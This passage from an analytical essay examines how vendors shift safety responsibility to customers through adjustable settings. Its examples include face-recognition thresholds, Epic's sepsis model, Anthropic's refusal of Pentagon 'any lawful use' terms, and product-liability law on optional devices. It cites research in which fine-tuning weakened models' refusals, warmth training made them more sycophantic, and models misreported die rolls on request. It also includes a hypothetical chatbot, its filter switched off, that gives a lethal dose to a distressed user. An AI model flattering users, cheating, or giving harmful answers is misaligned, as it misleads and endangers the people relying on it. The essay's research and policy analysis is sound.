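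OpenAI helps customers by publishing information about what its systems can and can't do. It also gives them a copy of an independent security audit once a year if they ask. But the clause that makes customers responsible for judging accuracy gives them no similar right to see OpenAI's tests of accuracy or bias.

Both companies also restrict some kinds of testing. OpenAI prohibits "unsolicited safety testing", Anthropic forbids attempts to get past its guardrails without permission, and both bar customers from reverse-engineering the service. These bans are reasonable, because an attacker could otherwise describe an attack as a test. OpenAI expressly allows customers to evaluate and benchmark its models, so Linden may measure wrong rejections. It is less clear whether Linden may try to trick its own product into ranking applicants by ethnicity, though a responsible company would want to run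 that test. A vendor that holds customers responsible for such failures should state plainly that customers may test for them.

Even a good test can go out of date, because the terms let OpenAI update its services. OpenAI promises notice only if an update materially reduces what the services can do, so it might not have to announce one that made the model a little harsher towards applicants with short credit histories. Linden would have to repeat its test after each update, but it might not know that one had happened.

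The terms handle this problem best for copyright. A customer can't search the training data for a magazine article, but Anthropic's indemnity covers claims about that data, so the cost falls on the company that knows more about it. The vendor also knows more than the customer about bias that a model learned in training, but there the customer bears most of the cost.

### When a vendor refuses to hand over control

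In 2026 Anthropic fought the US Defense Department, a large customer, to keep limits on how Claude could be used that the Department wanted removed. The company had signed a $200 million contract with the Department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). It had loosened its usual terms for national-security work but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

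Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts what followed, based on the appeal court's opinion. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the Department's systems posed a significant supply-chain risk, and three days later the Department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

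Anthropic challenged the decision and lost two to one in September. The majority held that the Department had "ample support" for finding a national-security risk of the kind covered by a 2018 procurement law. The government had also relied on a separate legal designation, which a federal judge in San Francisco had found unlawful in August. Anthropic said it disagreed with the appeal ruling and was considering further review.

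The term "any lawful use" would have suited a vendor that wanted to shift blame. If the Department had then used Claude to monitor citizens, Anthropic could have said that the customer chose the use and was responsible for obeying the law. Anthropic gave up the business instead, which is good evidence that vendors don't always prefer to leave the choice to the customer. It is weaker evidence of Anthropic's motives, because a company may refuse on principle and may also worry about its reputation or losing staff.

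The Department had a serious argument too. Its officials answer to Congress and the courts, whereas nobody elected Anthropic's managers to decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. A customer that builds its systems around a model also has reason to worry that the supplier may object to how it uses them. The argument about accountability is much stronger for a government than for Linden's landlords, who have no public mandate to ignore a vendor's limits. Yet the law doesn't always forbid what a vendor might reasonably refuse to help with, such as the 99-year look-back for criminal convictions in CrimSAFE.

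OpenAI also keeps limits for military customers. Its usage policies require national-security uses to have its approval in advance, and approved customers must preserve human judgement over the use of force and respect its prohibitions on mass domestic surveillance. As with Linden's reviewers, how well these limits work depends on how much the vendor knows about what the customer is doing, and a vendor that can't see how a military unit uses its model has to rely on the customer's account.

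## Do customer-controlled settings make AI systems less safe?

Some customer-controlled settings clearly can make AI systems less safe. In a laboratory test of the face-search software that UK police use, a third of searches for people who weren't in the database returned a wrong person at one threshold, and none did at another. But the vendor could have fixed the threshold at the worse value, giving every customer the bad result. The evidence is strong on how much harm a badly chosen value can do, but much weaker on whether customers would do less harm if they had no choice.

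### The comparison that would settle it

Researchers could test the effect of customer-controlled settings directly by letting randomly chosen customers of one AI product change its protections while the rest get fixed ones. They would then compare the harm to the people affected in each group, including harm from protections that are too strict, such as a blocked message from someone asking for help. Nobody seems to have run this test on a product in use.

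Two groups of customers wouldn't be enough anyway. Suppose a tenant-screening vendor divided its landlords into four groups and got these invented results.

| What the landlord gets | Reliable tenants wrongly rejected |
|---|---|
| A fixed threshold | 8% |
| An adjustable threshold with a harsh default | 15% |
| An adjustable threshold with a moderate default | 9% |
| The same, with error rates shown beside the control | 7% |

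The third row shows that the default caused most of the near-doubling in wrong rejections, so comparing only the first two rows would put too much blame on the control. The fourth row shows that landlords with good information do slightly better than the fixed threshold. The vendor would need to test another group to find out what happens when the person choosing the threshold earns a bonus for keeping flats full.

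Existing studies each answer part of this question. Laboratories have run the same software at several thresholds, which isolates the effect of the setting but doesn't involve customers. Hospitals and police forces have used the same product in different ways, but they also differ in their patients, staff and photographs. The *Nature* experiment on die rolls randomly assigned people to a dial or to written rules, but the participants were volunteers playing for small sums.

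### Amazon's default of 80

In July 2018 the ACLU, an American civil-liberties group, used Amazon's Rekognition software on its default settings to compare photographs of every member of Congress with 25,000 public arrest photos. *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (Snow, 2018) reports that the software wrongly matched 28 members, roughly one in 19, with people who had been arrested. Nearly 40% of the false matches were people of colour, who made up 20% of Congress. That disparity is based on about 11 people, but chance alone would produce one that large less than 2% of the time.

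Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the wrong threshold. A spokesperson said in Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018) that a score of 80 was acceptable for "photos of hot dogs, chairs, animals", but that police should use at least 95. A day later, Amazon raised its recommendation to 99. According to GeekWire, Amazon repeated the test at 99 with 850,000 faces and reported no false matches. Because this collection was much larger than the ACLU's, the result is good evidence that the threshold caused most of the ACLU's errors, but it doesn't show how many true matches police would miss at 99.

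The ACLU used Amazon's default settings, so its test measured what a customer would get without changing anything. Matt Wood, who helped lead Amazon's machine-learning business, wrote that nobody should throw away an oven because someone could set the temperature wrong, but in this case Amazon had chosen the setting. Customers who looked for better advice might not have found it. The ACLU (2018) pointed out that in June 2017 Amazon and the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, had published instructions for searching arrest photos that used a threshold of 85.

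The sheriff's office itself went further. "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold," it said in a statement quoted in Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*. For every search, the software gave deputies five possible matches, however weak, without their scores, according to a Washington Post report in the Daily Herald. A deputy therefore couldn't tell a match that scored 99 from one that scored 60. If the suspect had never been arrested in the county, all five people shown were innocent of the crime.

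Amazon knew about this arrangement because it had worked with the sheriff's office on the design, according to *About-Face*, a timeline by POGO, an American group that monitors government. When reporters revealed the missing threshold in early 2019, an Amazon executive defended it by saying that people reviewed every lead. Amazon then published guidelines that again told police to use a threshold of 99. The executive's defence has some merit, since leads that detectives investigate properly are less dangerous than automatic matches. But in that case, Amazon's advice had never matched how its best-known police customer worked.

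AWS told customers that the number of misidentifications was a direct result of the threshold they selected, but the Oregon case suggests three other contributors, each partly Amazon's responsibility: the default was meant for holiday photos, the recommended threshold changed from 85 to 95 to 99 percent, and the screen didn't show scores. The sheriff would have been just as free to choose a threshold if the default had been 99 percent and the screen had shown the scores.

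Amazon eventually took the choice of threshold away from police, and AWS now has a moratorium on their use of its face-matching functions in criminal investigations. Other customers, such as someone looking for family members in holiday videos, can still choose a threshold of 80. The moratorium prevents false matches on Rekognition in these investigations, whatever threshold a detective would have chosen, but it also prevents true matches, and police can buy software from another vendor.

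### One threshold for every UK police force

UK police search a database of about 19 million custody photographs using software from Cognitec, a German company. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a test that the Home Office commissioned, is the best single piece of evidence on what a threshold does. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 images, mostly real custody photos. The volunteer was in the database in 3,513 searches and absent in 3,914, so any match in the second group was false.

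The table gives the share of searches that found the right person, then the share that returned somebody when the right person wasn't there.

| Threshold | Right person found | False match, all | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% |
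| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% |

The software, photographs and people were the same in every row. Across 1,000 searches for people in the database and 1,000 for people who aren't, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 loses 16 true matches and prevents 25 false ones. Raising it again to 0.90 loses another 55 true matches and prevents two more false ones. On these photographs, 0.85 looks like by far the best of the five thresholds.

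Error rates differ widely between groups, which the averages don't show. At a threshold of 0.80, searches for Black women returned a false match 9.9% of the time, compared with 0.4% for Black men and 0.1% for white women. A false match could make a suspect of the person in the database who looks like the volunteer in the photograph, and that person usually belongs to the same group. At 0.90 the false matches disappear, but the software misses 13% of Black people who are in the database, 9% of white people and 2% of Asian people. Error rates differ between groups at every threshold in the table, though the differences at 0.85 are small.

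In September 2024 officials told chief constables about the bias, and the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold. A month later it reversed the order because forces complained of fewer leads, according to Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. The NPCC wrote in its documents that the change had greatly reduced bias by race, age and sex but had damaged "operational effectiveness".

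This comes closer than any laboratory test to showing how customers use a control in practice. It doesn't show whether they chose well, because the documents give the number of leads but not how many were correct. In the laboratory, even raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 would lose fewer than one in ten true matches. If that held for police photographs, most of the lost leads must have been wrong. But the laboratory used clear pictures taken at close range, and a blurred still from a shop camera gets a lower score even when the match is correct. The forces may therefore have lost hundreds of genuine suspects. They could find out by running the original images from solved cases, where other evidence confirmed the culprit, at both thresholds.

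The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell the reporters what the threshold is. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's findings says that at the police's setting the software finds more than 99% of people who are in the database. In the table, only thresholds of about 0.80 or lower reach that rate, which suggests the police's threshold is in that range. The summary doesn't give the false-match rates beside the 99%, and says only that the bias occurs "in a limited set of circumstances".

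Nobody outside the police seems to have had much influence on the choice of threshold. The Home Office bought the software but issues no guidance on thresholds, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2026). One chief constable sets the threshold for all forces on the NPCC's behalf. The data-protection regulator learned of the bias more than a year after the chiefs did. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls it "disappointing" that the regulator was not told, since it had been in regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

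Cognitec gave a different explanation, telling reporters that the police were running a 2020 version and that several later updates had improved accuracy and greatly reduced bias (Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). US government tests support the general claim. Between 2018 and 2024, the company's false-match rate for West African women over 65, the group with the most errors, fell from 1.9% to 0.5%. So a customer's failure to upgrade can do as much harm as its choice of threshold. The Home Office has bought a replacement from another company, Idemia, and says it can run at settings with no significant difference between groups. If so, the police would no longer have to accept bias to get leads, and who controls the threshold would matter much less.

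It is unclear how many people the current setting has harmed. By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, Wilding and Boffey found, but nobody knows how many people officers questioned by mistake. Staff trained to compare faces check the results, and then an investigator checks them again, which should remove many errors. In November 2026 the police inspectorate found that this safeguard was uneven. Some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead, and in a small number of cases officers relied too heavily on a match and took inappropriate action, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). Inspectors also found that users had uploaded pictures that were blurred or showed several faces.

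Police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software. In 2024 the share was 56%. The police may have lowered the threshold again, enlarged the database or started submitting different kinds of image, but outsiders can't tell which while the threshold is secret.

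An earlier National Physical Laboratory test shows that a small adjustment can also have little downside. The laboratory tested NeoFace, the software behind the live cameras that London's Metropolitan Police use to look for wanted people in crowds. NeoFace's default match threshold was 0.6. The laboratory found one false match at 0.62 and none at 0.64, ID Tech reported. A force that raised the threshold by a few hundredths would have protected passers-by better than one that kept the default. No force could have made that change if the vendor had locked the threshold at 0.6.

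### When the hospital has to tune the model

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. Epic, whose software holds patients' records at many US hospitals, sells a model that gives each patient a risk score and alerts staff when the score exceeds a threshold the hospital picks. Hundreds of hospitals were using it before anyone outside the company had published a serious test. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on the records of 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays.

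At a threshold within the range Epic recommended, its sepsis model set off alerts in 18% of hospital stays and still missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. Only about one alert in eight was right. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the findings, arguing that the researchers had left out the tuning a hospital has to do before using the model on real patients.

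Epic's answer fails if tuning means moving the threshold. The researchers also measured the area under the ROC curve, which covers every threshold. This is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so a coin toss would score 0.5. The model scored 0.63, far below the figure its developer had reported. Lowering the threshold would cause more false alarms, and nurses who already get seven for every real one will stop responding quickly.

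The disagreement was partly about what counts as sepsis. Karandeep Singh, who led the study, said Epic wasn't wrong in its own analysis but had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful (University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). Billing codes record what the hospital charged for, often after the patient has gone home. A hospital administrator can quickly change the threshold, but not the definition Epic's engineers used to train the model. Singh also argued that Epic deserves more scrutiny because it both builds models and controls which other developers' models hospitals can easily run (Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021).

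Epic has a much better argument if tuning means retraining the model on the hospital's own patients. A later study of nine hospitals found that the same model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, so no fixed version would have suited all nine (University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*). In 2022 Epic redesigned the model, adopted a more standard definition of sepsis, and began recommending that hospitals train the model on their own data before use. In effect, the company accepted both criticisms by fixing what only it could fix and giving hospitals a more useful control than the threshold. But retraining takes data and statisticians, so a small rural hospital may get less from it than Michigan would.

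The way a hospital uses an alert matters too. MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, ran a randomised trial of Epic's original model with about 600 patients in its emergency department. For half of them, the software sent its warnings to both the doctor and a pharmacist. Those patients got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others, and spent more days alive and out of hospital over the following month. The same model had performed poorly at Michigan, and the trial is the best evidence here that a hospital can set up a mediocre model in a way that helps patients. But the trial compared alerts with no alerts, not local choices with the vendor's, so we can't tell from it how much the pharmacists contributed.

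A hospital's choices can also introduce errors into software that doesn't predict anything. In *A usability and safety analysis of electronic health records*, Ratwani and colleagues (2018) asked emergency doctors at four US hospitals to carry out the same six tasks, such as ordering a scan or prescribing a drug, on their own hospital's records system. Two hospitals used Epic and two used Cerner, and each had customised its system. The vendor was a poor guide to how safe the customised system was.

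When doctors ordered a steroid in steadily decreasing doses, the share who made a mistake ranged from 17% at one hospital to 50% at another. For a common painkiller, it ranged from zero to 30%. Some tasks took about nine times as long at one hospital as at another. Each site had only 12 to 15 doctors, so the gaps in error rates reflect the mistakes of a few people, and the hospitals differed in training as well as software. Local configuration still probably caused some of the errors, since a hospital that sets up a ready-made order for the decreasing doses saves its doctors from typing each one. A vendor could ship that order to every customer, which would also help hospitals that configure their systems carelessly.

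### EviCore's dial

EviCore, which is owned by the insurer Cigna, decides for health insurers whether to pay for a scan or an operation. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in October 2024 that it uses an algorithm to estimate the chance that its reviewers would approve each request. Requests above a threshold, which some insiders called "the dial", are approved immediately. The rest go to nurses and doctors, who can refuse them.

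Turning up the dial can lead to more refusals, even though the algorithm itself can't refuse anyone. Suppose it scores 1,000 requests, of which 600 have at least a 95% chance of approval, 250 have between 75% and 95%, and 150 have less. Reviewers look at 150 requests with the dial at 75 and 400 with it at 95. If they refuse one in ten of the extra 250, 25 more patients go without treatment, although the software rated all of their requests as likely to be approved. Others wait longer, and some of their doctors give up on the paperwork.

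Some of those 25 may have asked for scans they didn't need. We can't tell how many from the dial alone, and a cautious designer would also send doubtful requests to a doctor. The worry is the financial motive for turning the dial. According to the reporters, EviCore told insurers that they would save $3 for every $1 they paid it, and some of its contracts let it profit when spending on care fell. Its salespeople boasted of increasing denials by 15%.

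Unlike the vendors in the earlier cases, who blamed customers for the threshold, EviCore operated the threshold itself, and its insurer customers wanted the results. Fixing the threshold would protect patients only if someone with no share in the savings chose the value. EviCore could have locked it at 95 for every insurer and called that a safety standard, since people would then check more of the decisions. The landlord with the untested slider and the police chief who wants leads have weaker versions of the same incentive.

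### Protections that stayed off

Software security offers clearer evidence about defaults, because exposed records are easier to count than unfair rejections. In each of the next two cases, neither of which involved an AI model, the vendor made a protection optional, many customers left it off, and the vendor initially blamed the customers.

Microsoft's Power Apps lets organisations build websites without much programming. In 2021, when a website published a list from its database, such as the times of free appointments, anyone could read the underlying data unless the builder had switched on a setting called table permissions. That August, the security company UpGuard reported in *By Design* that it had found 38 million exposed records at 47 organisations, including American Airlines, Ford, the state of Indiana and New York City's schools. The records included details from Covid contact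 tracing and job applicants' social security numbers.

UpGuard had reported the problem to Microsoft in June. Microsoft closed the case within days because the software was behaving as designed. That was true, and Microsoft's documentation did explain the setting. But Microsoft was also one of the 47 organizations that had exposed data. Its own teams had exposed their colleagues' details, which makes it hard to believe that the other 46 were unusually careless. Microsoft then turned table permissions on by default for new websites, so builders no longer had to turn them on to protect data, and released a tool to check old sites. Builders can still publish a list openly, but they now have to choose to do so.

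Snowflake stores data for other companies. In the spring of 2024, criminals used stolen passwords to get into its customers' accounts. Mandiant, the security firm that investigated, notified about 165 organisations that they might be affected. The criminals stole call records covering nearly all of AT&T's mobile customers. The accounts they entered did not use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. Snowflake said nobody had breached its own platform, and its terms made customers responsible for how their staff logged in.

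Snowflake's customers deserve some of the blame, since some of the stolen passwords were four years old and still worked. But Snowflake left multi-factor authentication off by default, and administrators had no simple way to require it of every user without routing logins through another company's system. Snowflake was holding its customers responsible for a protection that it had made hard for them to enforce. In July 2024 it gave administrators a control that made multi-factor authentication compulsory, and in October it made that requirement the default for people using passwords on new accounts.

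The roughly 165 organisations were under 2% of Snowflake's customers, so most customers got through the attack without harm, either because they had turned on the protection or because nobody had stolen their passwords. Neither vendor has published the rates before and after its change, but Microsoft has a figure from another product. In 2019 it began turning on a package of login protections for new business customers, and in 2022 it reported that organisations with the package had 80% fewer compromised accounts than its customers in general. Those organisations could switch the package off, but few did. New customers differ from old ones in other ways, so the package may not account for the full 80%, but the gap is large enough that it probably accounts for a good part of it.

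Most of the benefit seems to come from changing the default, which vendors can do without removing the setting. This weakens the case for abolishing settings, except where customers such as EviCore's insurers have a reason to choose the dangerous value. They could override a safer default in a minute or so.

Safe defaults are harder to choose for AI products than for login protections. Almost nobody is harmed when a bank asks for a second proof of identity, so requiring it is clearly the safe default. A strict default in tenant screening keeps out many good tenants along with some bad ones, so someone has to decide whose harm counts before they can tell which default is safe.

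### Ordinary instructions to language models

Standing instructions and further training can change how safely a language model behaves, even though they don't look like safety settings and even if the company using them intends nothing improper.

In 2025 Giskard, a French company that tests AI systems, measured how often leading models resisted making things up. When the standing instructions told a model to be concise, most did worse, by as much as 20%. Correcting a false premise takes more words than accepting it. If a customer asks a pharmacy's chatbot why two drugs cancel each other out, when they don't, a short answer leaves little room to say so. The pharmacy may have asked for brevity because its customers read on phones, and it would have no reason to suspect that this would affect accuracy.

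Further training can have a similar effect. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*, used harmless examples to train five models to answer in a friendlier way. Error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points on some tasks, including medical questions and conspiracy theories. The friendlier models were also about 40% more likely to agree with a user's false belief, especially if the user sounded sad. Accuracy did not fall in the same way when the researchers trained models to be colder, so the loss came from learning to be friendlier, not from further training itself.

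The friendlier models still did about as well as before on standard tests, so a company that ran those tests after training its chatbot would conclude that nothing had gone wrong. A vendor's advice to "test the model" would not help, because the company had already done so. The vendor has an advantage because it sees thousands of customers train its models, and it could offer each of them a test for the side effects it has seen before.

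Training can weaken a model's refusals even when it isn't meant to give the model a new personality. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3.5 on a widely used collection of everyday instructions and answers. Its rate of harmful responses to a set of dangerous requests rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. Adding examples of safe behaviour to the training data reduced this effect but did not eliminate it. GPT-3.5 is several generations old and vendors have had time to improve their defences, so current models shouldn't be expected to produce the same numbers. The result still matters for assigning blame because a customer can weaken a model's refusals without using bad examples or having bad intentions.

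The missing comparison would be fairly easy to run for these two kinds of control. A vendor could take 100 real customers' instructions, ask the model the same questions with and without them, and count the harmful and false answers. It could then repeat the test with its own fixed set of instructions. Some customers' versions would surely be safer than the vendor's, since a hospital's pharmacists, for example, know which mistakes are dangerous.

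Some evidence suggests that customer-controlled settings can make AI systems safer. In a *Nature* study of die rolls, researchers tested ways to stop language models from cheating when a person asked them to. General reminders to be ethical, placed where a vendor or developer would put them, had little effect. A specific ban on misreporting the rolls, added to the user's message, worked best. A vendor can't write such a specific rule in advance for every customer's task, so it has to give customers a place to write their own.

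## Can a vendor shed legal duties by making safety optional?

In some American states, a manufacturer that sells a safety device as an optional extra is not liable when a well-informed customer declines it and someone gets hurt. Judges developed this rule in cases about buses, mowers and loading docks, and it is uncertain whether they would extend it to a chatbot's filter. EU law makes it harder for vendors to shed responsibility. The EU's AI Act assigns separate duties to vendors and their customers, and a new directive on defective products stops a vendor from using a contract to limit its liability to an injured person.

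### Three approaches to optional equipment

John Bexiga was 18 and still at school when a punch press crushed his hand in 1966. He was placing metal discs on the machine by hand and lowering the ram with a pedal. The press came with nothing to keep hands away from the ram, because makers of small presses left buyers to install protection, according to the Supreme Court of New Jersey's *Bexiga v. Havir Mfg. Corp* (1972). An engineer testified that buyers almost never did. Makers did fit large presses with buttons that required both of the operator's hands, and the same buttons would have suited every normal use of Bexiga's machine.

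In *Bilotta v. Kelley Co., Inc* (Wahl, 1984), the court adopted for Minnesota the rule that a manufacturer cannot delegate its duty to design a reasonably safe product. A loading ramp at a warehouse had fallen when a truck pulled away, and the forklift standing on it tipped over and pinned a day labourer by the neck. The ramp's manufacturer sold a "panic stop" that catches a falling ramp within three inches, but the warehouse had a cheaper model without one. The court held that a jury could find the manufacturer liable even though it had expected the buyer to add a safety device.

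The manufacturer argued that knowledgeable buyers who decline a safety device should bear the risk. Wahl replied that a whole industry could then sell "stripped down" machines and leave its customers liable for the accidents. She would allow an exception only if the equipment had several uses and the device would interfere with those that don't require it.

Other courts have adopted a broader optional-equipment exception, which began with a 1978 New York decision. Kelly (2016), in *Parks v. Ariens Company*, argues that because a machine can be reasonably safe for some uses without the device, a maker that leaves the choice to an informed buyer has met its duty, not delegated it. She also objects that Minnesota's version makes people pay for equipment they know they don't need.

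A third group of courts weighs risk and utility case by case. *Danger Is My Business* (Ausness, 2014) describes the economic reasoning behind this test, which is that a manufacturer should keep spending on safety until the next dollar would prevent less than a dollar's worth of harm. The jury in the Minnesota case put the labourer's damages at $2.3 million. A panic stop that added $400 to the price of a ramp would therefore pay for itself if it prevented one such accident for every 5,750 ramps. Courts can also consider how a safer design would affect the range of products on sale, so they may allow a device to remain optional even if it passes this calculation.

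In a 1982 Michigan case, a forklift maker that had offered driver protection as an option won because the claimant couldn't show that a rollover was foreseeable. FBT Gibbons' *When Buyers Choose and Manufacturers Pay*, written for lawyers who defend manufacturers, says that a minority of states still follow the non-delegable duty and only a handful have explicitly adopted the optional-equipment exception. The firm wants more states to adopt the exception because it considers the exception predictable. New York has applied it for decades, but its judges still disagree about what it means.

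### The school bus without an alarm

The leading case is the New York Court of Appeals' *Scarangella v. Thomas Built* (1999). Concetta Scarangella drove school buses for the Huntington Coach company. In September 1988, a colleague reversed a new bus into her in the company's parking yard. The manufacturer, Thomas Built Buses, had offered an alarm that would sound whenever the bus was in reverse, but Huntington had declined it.

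Kevin Clifford, Huntington's president, had worked there for more than 30 years and ran 190 buses. He knew about the alarm but said "it screams". The yard was in the middle of a residential neighbourhood where people were already complaining about noise, and parking the buses took a lot of reversing. Clifford told his drivers to be careful and sound the ordinary horn instead. Scarangella argued that every school bus needs an alarm because it has a large blind spot behind it, but she offered no specific evidence for this.

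The court ruled for the manufacturer. It held that a product is not defective for lack of an optional safety device if three conditions hold:

1. The buyer knows the product and its use thoroughly, and actually knows that the device is available.
2. The product has normal uses in which it isn't unreasonably dangerous without the device.
3. The buyer is in a position to weigh the benefits and risks of going without it, given how the buyer plans to use the product.

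Pigott (2009), in *Passante v Agway Consumer Prods., Inc*, later explained how Huntington's purchase met them. The company was an expert buyer, and its buses reversed only in the yard, where there were no schoolchildren. It could also judge much better than the manufacturer how well horns and training would work there and how much the noise would matter to the neighbours.

As Chief Judge DiFiore pointed out in *Fasolas v. Bobcat of New York, Inc.* in 2019, there was no evidence that the driver had sounded the horn, and Scarangella said she hadn't heard one. The manufacturer was excused even though the buyer's substitute for the alarm had apparently failed. The exception therefore moved responsibility from the manufacturer, which Scarangella could sue, to her employer, Huntington, which New York's workers' compensation law shielded from direct liability to its employees.

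The *Scarangella* rule is still more demanding than the rule that protected CoreLogic, which won because its customer's later choices had caused the refusal. A manufacturer relying on *Scarangella* must also show that the customer was well placed to choose.

### Proving the conditions

A buyer who never heard of the device doesn't meet the first condition. In *Mariani v Guardian Fences of WNY, Inc* (2021), a reversing truck hit a man. His employer, who had bought the truck, testified that he "didn't know" a reversing alarm was an option, and the New York Appellate Division, Fourth Department, refused to dismiss the claim against the sellers.

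Kelly accepted much weaker evidence of knowledge. Timothy Parks died in 2013 when his riding mower went over the edge of an embankment and landed on him. The manufacturer offered a roll bar and seat belt, which it recommended for slopes. The dealer who had sold Parks the used mower seven years earlier couldn't remember mentioning them, and his signed checklists from that year were gone. But he said he told every customer about them, and nobody had evidence that he ever failed to. Kelly held that this satisfied the condition.

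A software vendor could prove more, because it can log when a customer saw a warning and clicked past it. The log would show that the customer knew the protection existed, but not that the customer had the thorough knowledge of the product that the first condition also requires.

The second condition kept the companies in the *Passante* case from getting the claim dismissed. Samuel Passante, a warehouse worker, lowered a hinged ramp onto a truck by walking along it. He was standing on the ramp's lip when the driver pulled away, and he fell. His employer had known it could buy a restraint to hold trucks in place and had decided not to. But in its sales brochure, the manufacturer called the gap between dock and truck a "Danger Zone" and warned that trailers creep forward even with the brakes on and the wheels blocked. Pigott used the brochure as evidence that the ramp was dangerous in ordinary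 use without a restraint, and let the claim go ahead.

Judge Smith dissented. He thought the brochure showed only typical sales enthusiasm, and he noted that even the cheapest restraint would have raised the ramp's price by more than half. He also thought the court had misread its own rule, because the condition requires only that some buyers can normally use the product safely without the device. Those buyers, he thought, should decide for themselves. Ten years later, another judge of the same court quoted Smith's reading as if it were the court's own.

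AI vendors also sell and advertise optional protections. If a vendor promotes a jailbreak detector by warning that no public chatbot is safe without one, a future claimant may be able to use that warning as evidence against the vendor.

### A loader rented for two days

Elias Fasolas rented a Bobcat loader, a small ride-on machine with an open-fronted cab, to clear land on his family's property. It came with a toothed bucket for digging. A nine-foot tree, still rooted, slid past the bucket into the cab and crushed him. Bobcat sold a kit with a thick plastic door for $800 to $1,000, but the rental company, Taylor, had not bought it for its $22,000 loaders. The kit was standard with attachments that throw up debris, such as a brush saw. Bobcat didn't recommend it with the bucket, because the bucket was for moving soil and the door would make it harder to see and get out.

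A jury awarded $1 million, assigning half the fault to Taylor and a quarter each to the manufacturer and its distributor. The trial judge had told the jurors to decide whether the loader was reasonably safe for the rental market. A lower appeals court then held that the *Scarangella* exception never applies when the buyer is a rental company.

DiFiore and five colleagues disagreed and ordered a new trial against the Bobcat companies. She reasoned that renting is how a machine reaches its user, not a use of the machine. A rental company may know its customers and can refuse to rent to unsuitable ones, and Taylor's staff said they questioned people about their planned job. Unlike Scarangella's employer, Taylor could be sued, which gave it a financial reason to care about safety. But DiFiore held that the evidence didn't entitle Bobcat to win outright, and she left the trial judge to decide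 whether a new jury should consider the exception.

Judge Rivera, the only dissenter, thought the renter was the person who needed to understand the choice. Taylor did not control how anyone used the loader after it left the shop. She argued that a rental company could be sure of avoiding liability only if it bought every safety device or stopped renting the machine. Many renters are weekend gardeners who get a five-minute explanation, and she doubted that they could weigh risks a manufacturer would normally assess. Bobcat could instead have required rental companies, by contract, to explain the door to each customer.

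DiFiore is right that a rental company can know more than the manufacturer about who will use a machine. But it isn't clear that Taylor knew enough about this machine. According to Rivera, both Taylor employees who testified learned about the door only after Fasolas died, and the 20-item delivery checklist didn't mention it by name. If a new jury believed them, Bobcat would fail the first condition even under DiFiore's view of the law.

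Companies that build on foundation models are often in Taylor's position. Linden, the invented screening company, buys a model from a vendor and supplies a product to landlords whose offices it never sees. By DiFiore's reasoning, the vendor might rely on Linden's knowledge if Linden vets its landlords and limits what they can do. Rivera's objection is even stronger here than in the loader case, because a rejected tenant may not know that the software has any optional protections, while Fasolas could at least see that his cab had no door.

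### One filter, two customers

The *Scarangella* conditions apply to AI only as an illustration. US courts may not treat software or an online service as a product, in which case product liability law wouldn't apply. That law also deals mainly with physical injuries, so it offers little to someone who loses a flat or a job.

Suppose a vendor sells a chatbot with a filter that blocks talk of self-harm, and a hospital and a small online garden shop both switch the filter off. The hospital's psychiatrists use the chatbot to summarise patients' notes, and the filter blocked any that mentioned suicide. Before switching it off, the hospital ran 1,000 old notes through the system, and the filter blocked 140. Only clinical staff can use the chatbot, and they check each summary against the notes.

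The shop's chatbot answers questions from the public. Its filter blocked someone who asked whether a weedkiller was dangerous to dogs, so the owner found a switch labelled "content filter" and turned it off. A month later, a woman in distress asks how much of the weedkiller would kill a person. The chatbot tells her, and she is badly injured.

| Condition | Hospital | Garden shop |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the product and the filter | Yes, it tested both | Knows that the filter exists, but little about what it blocks |
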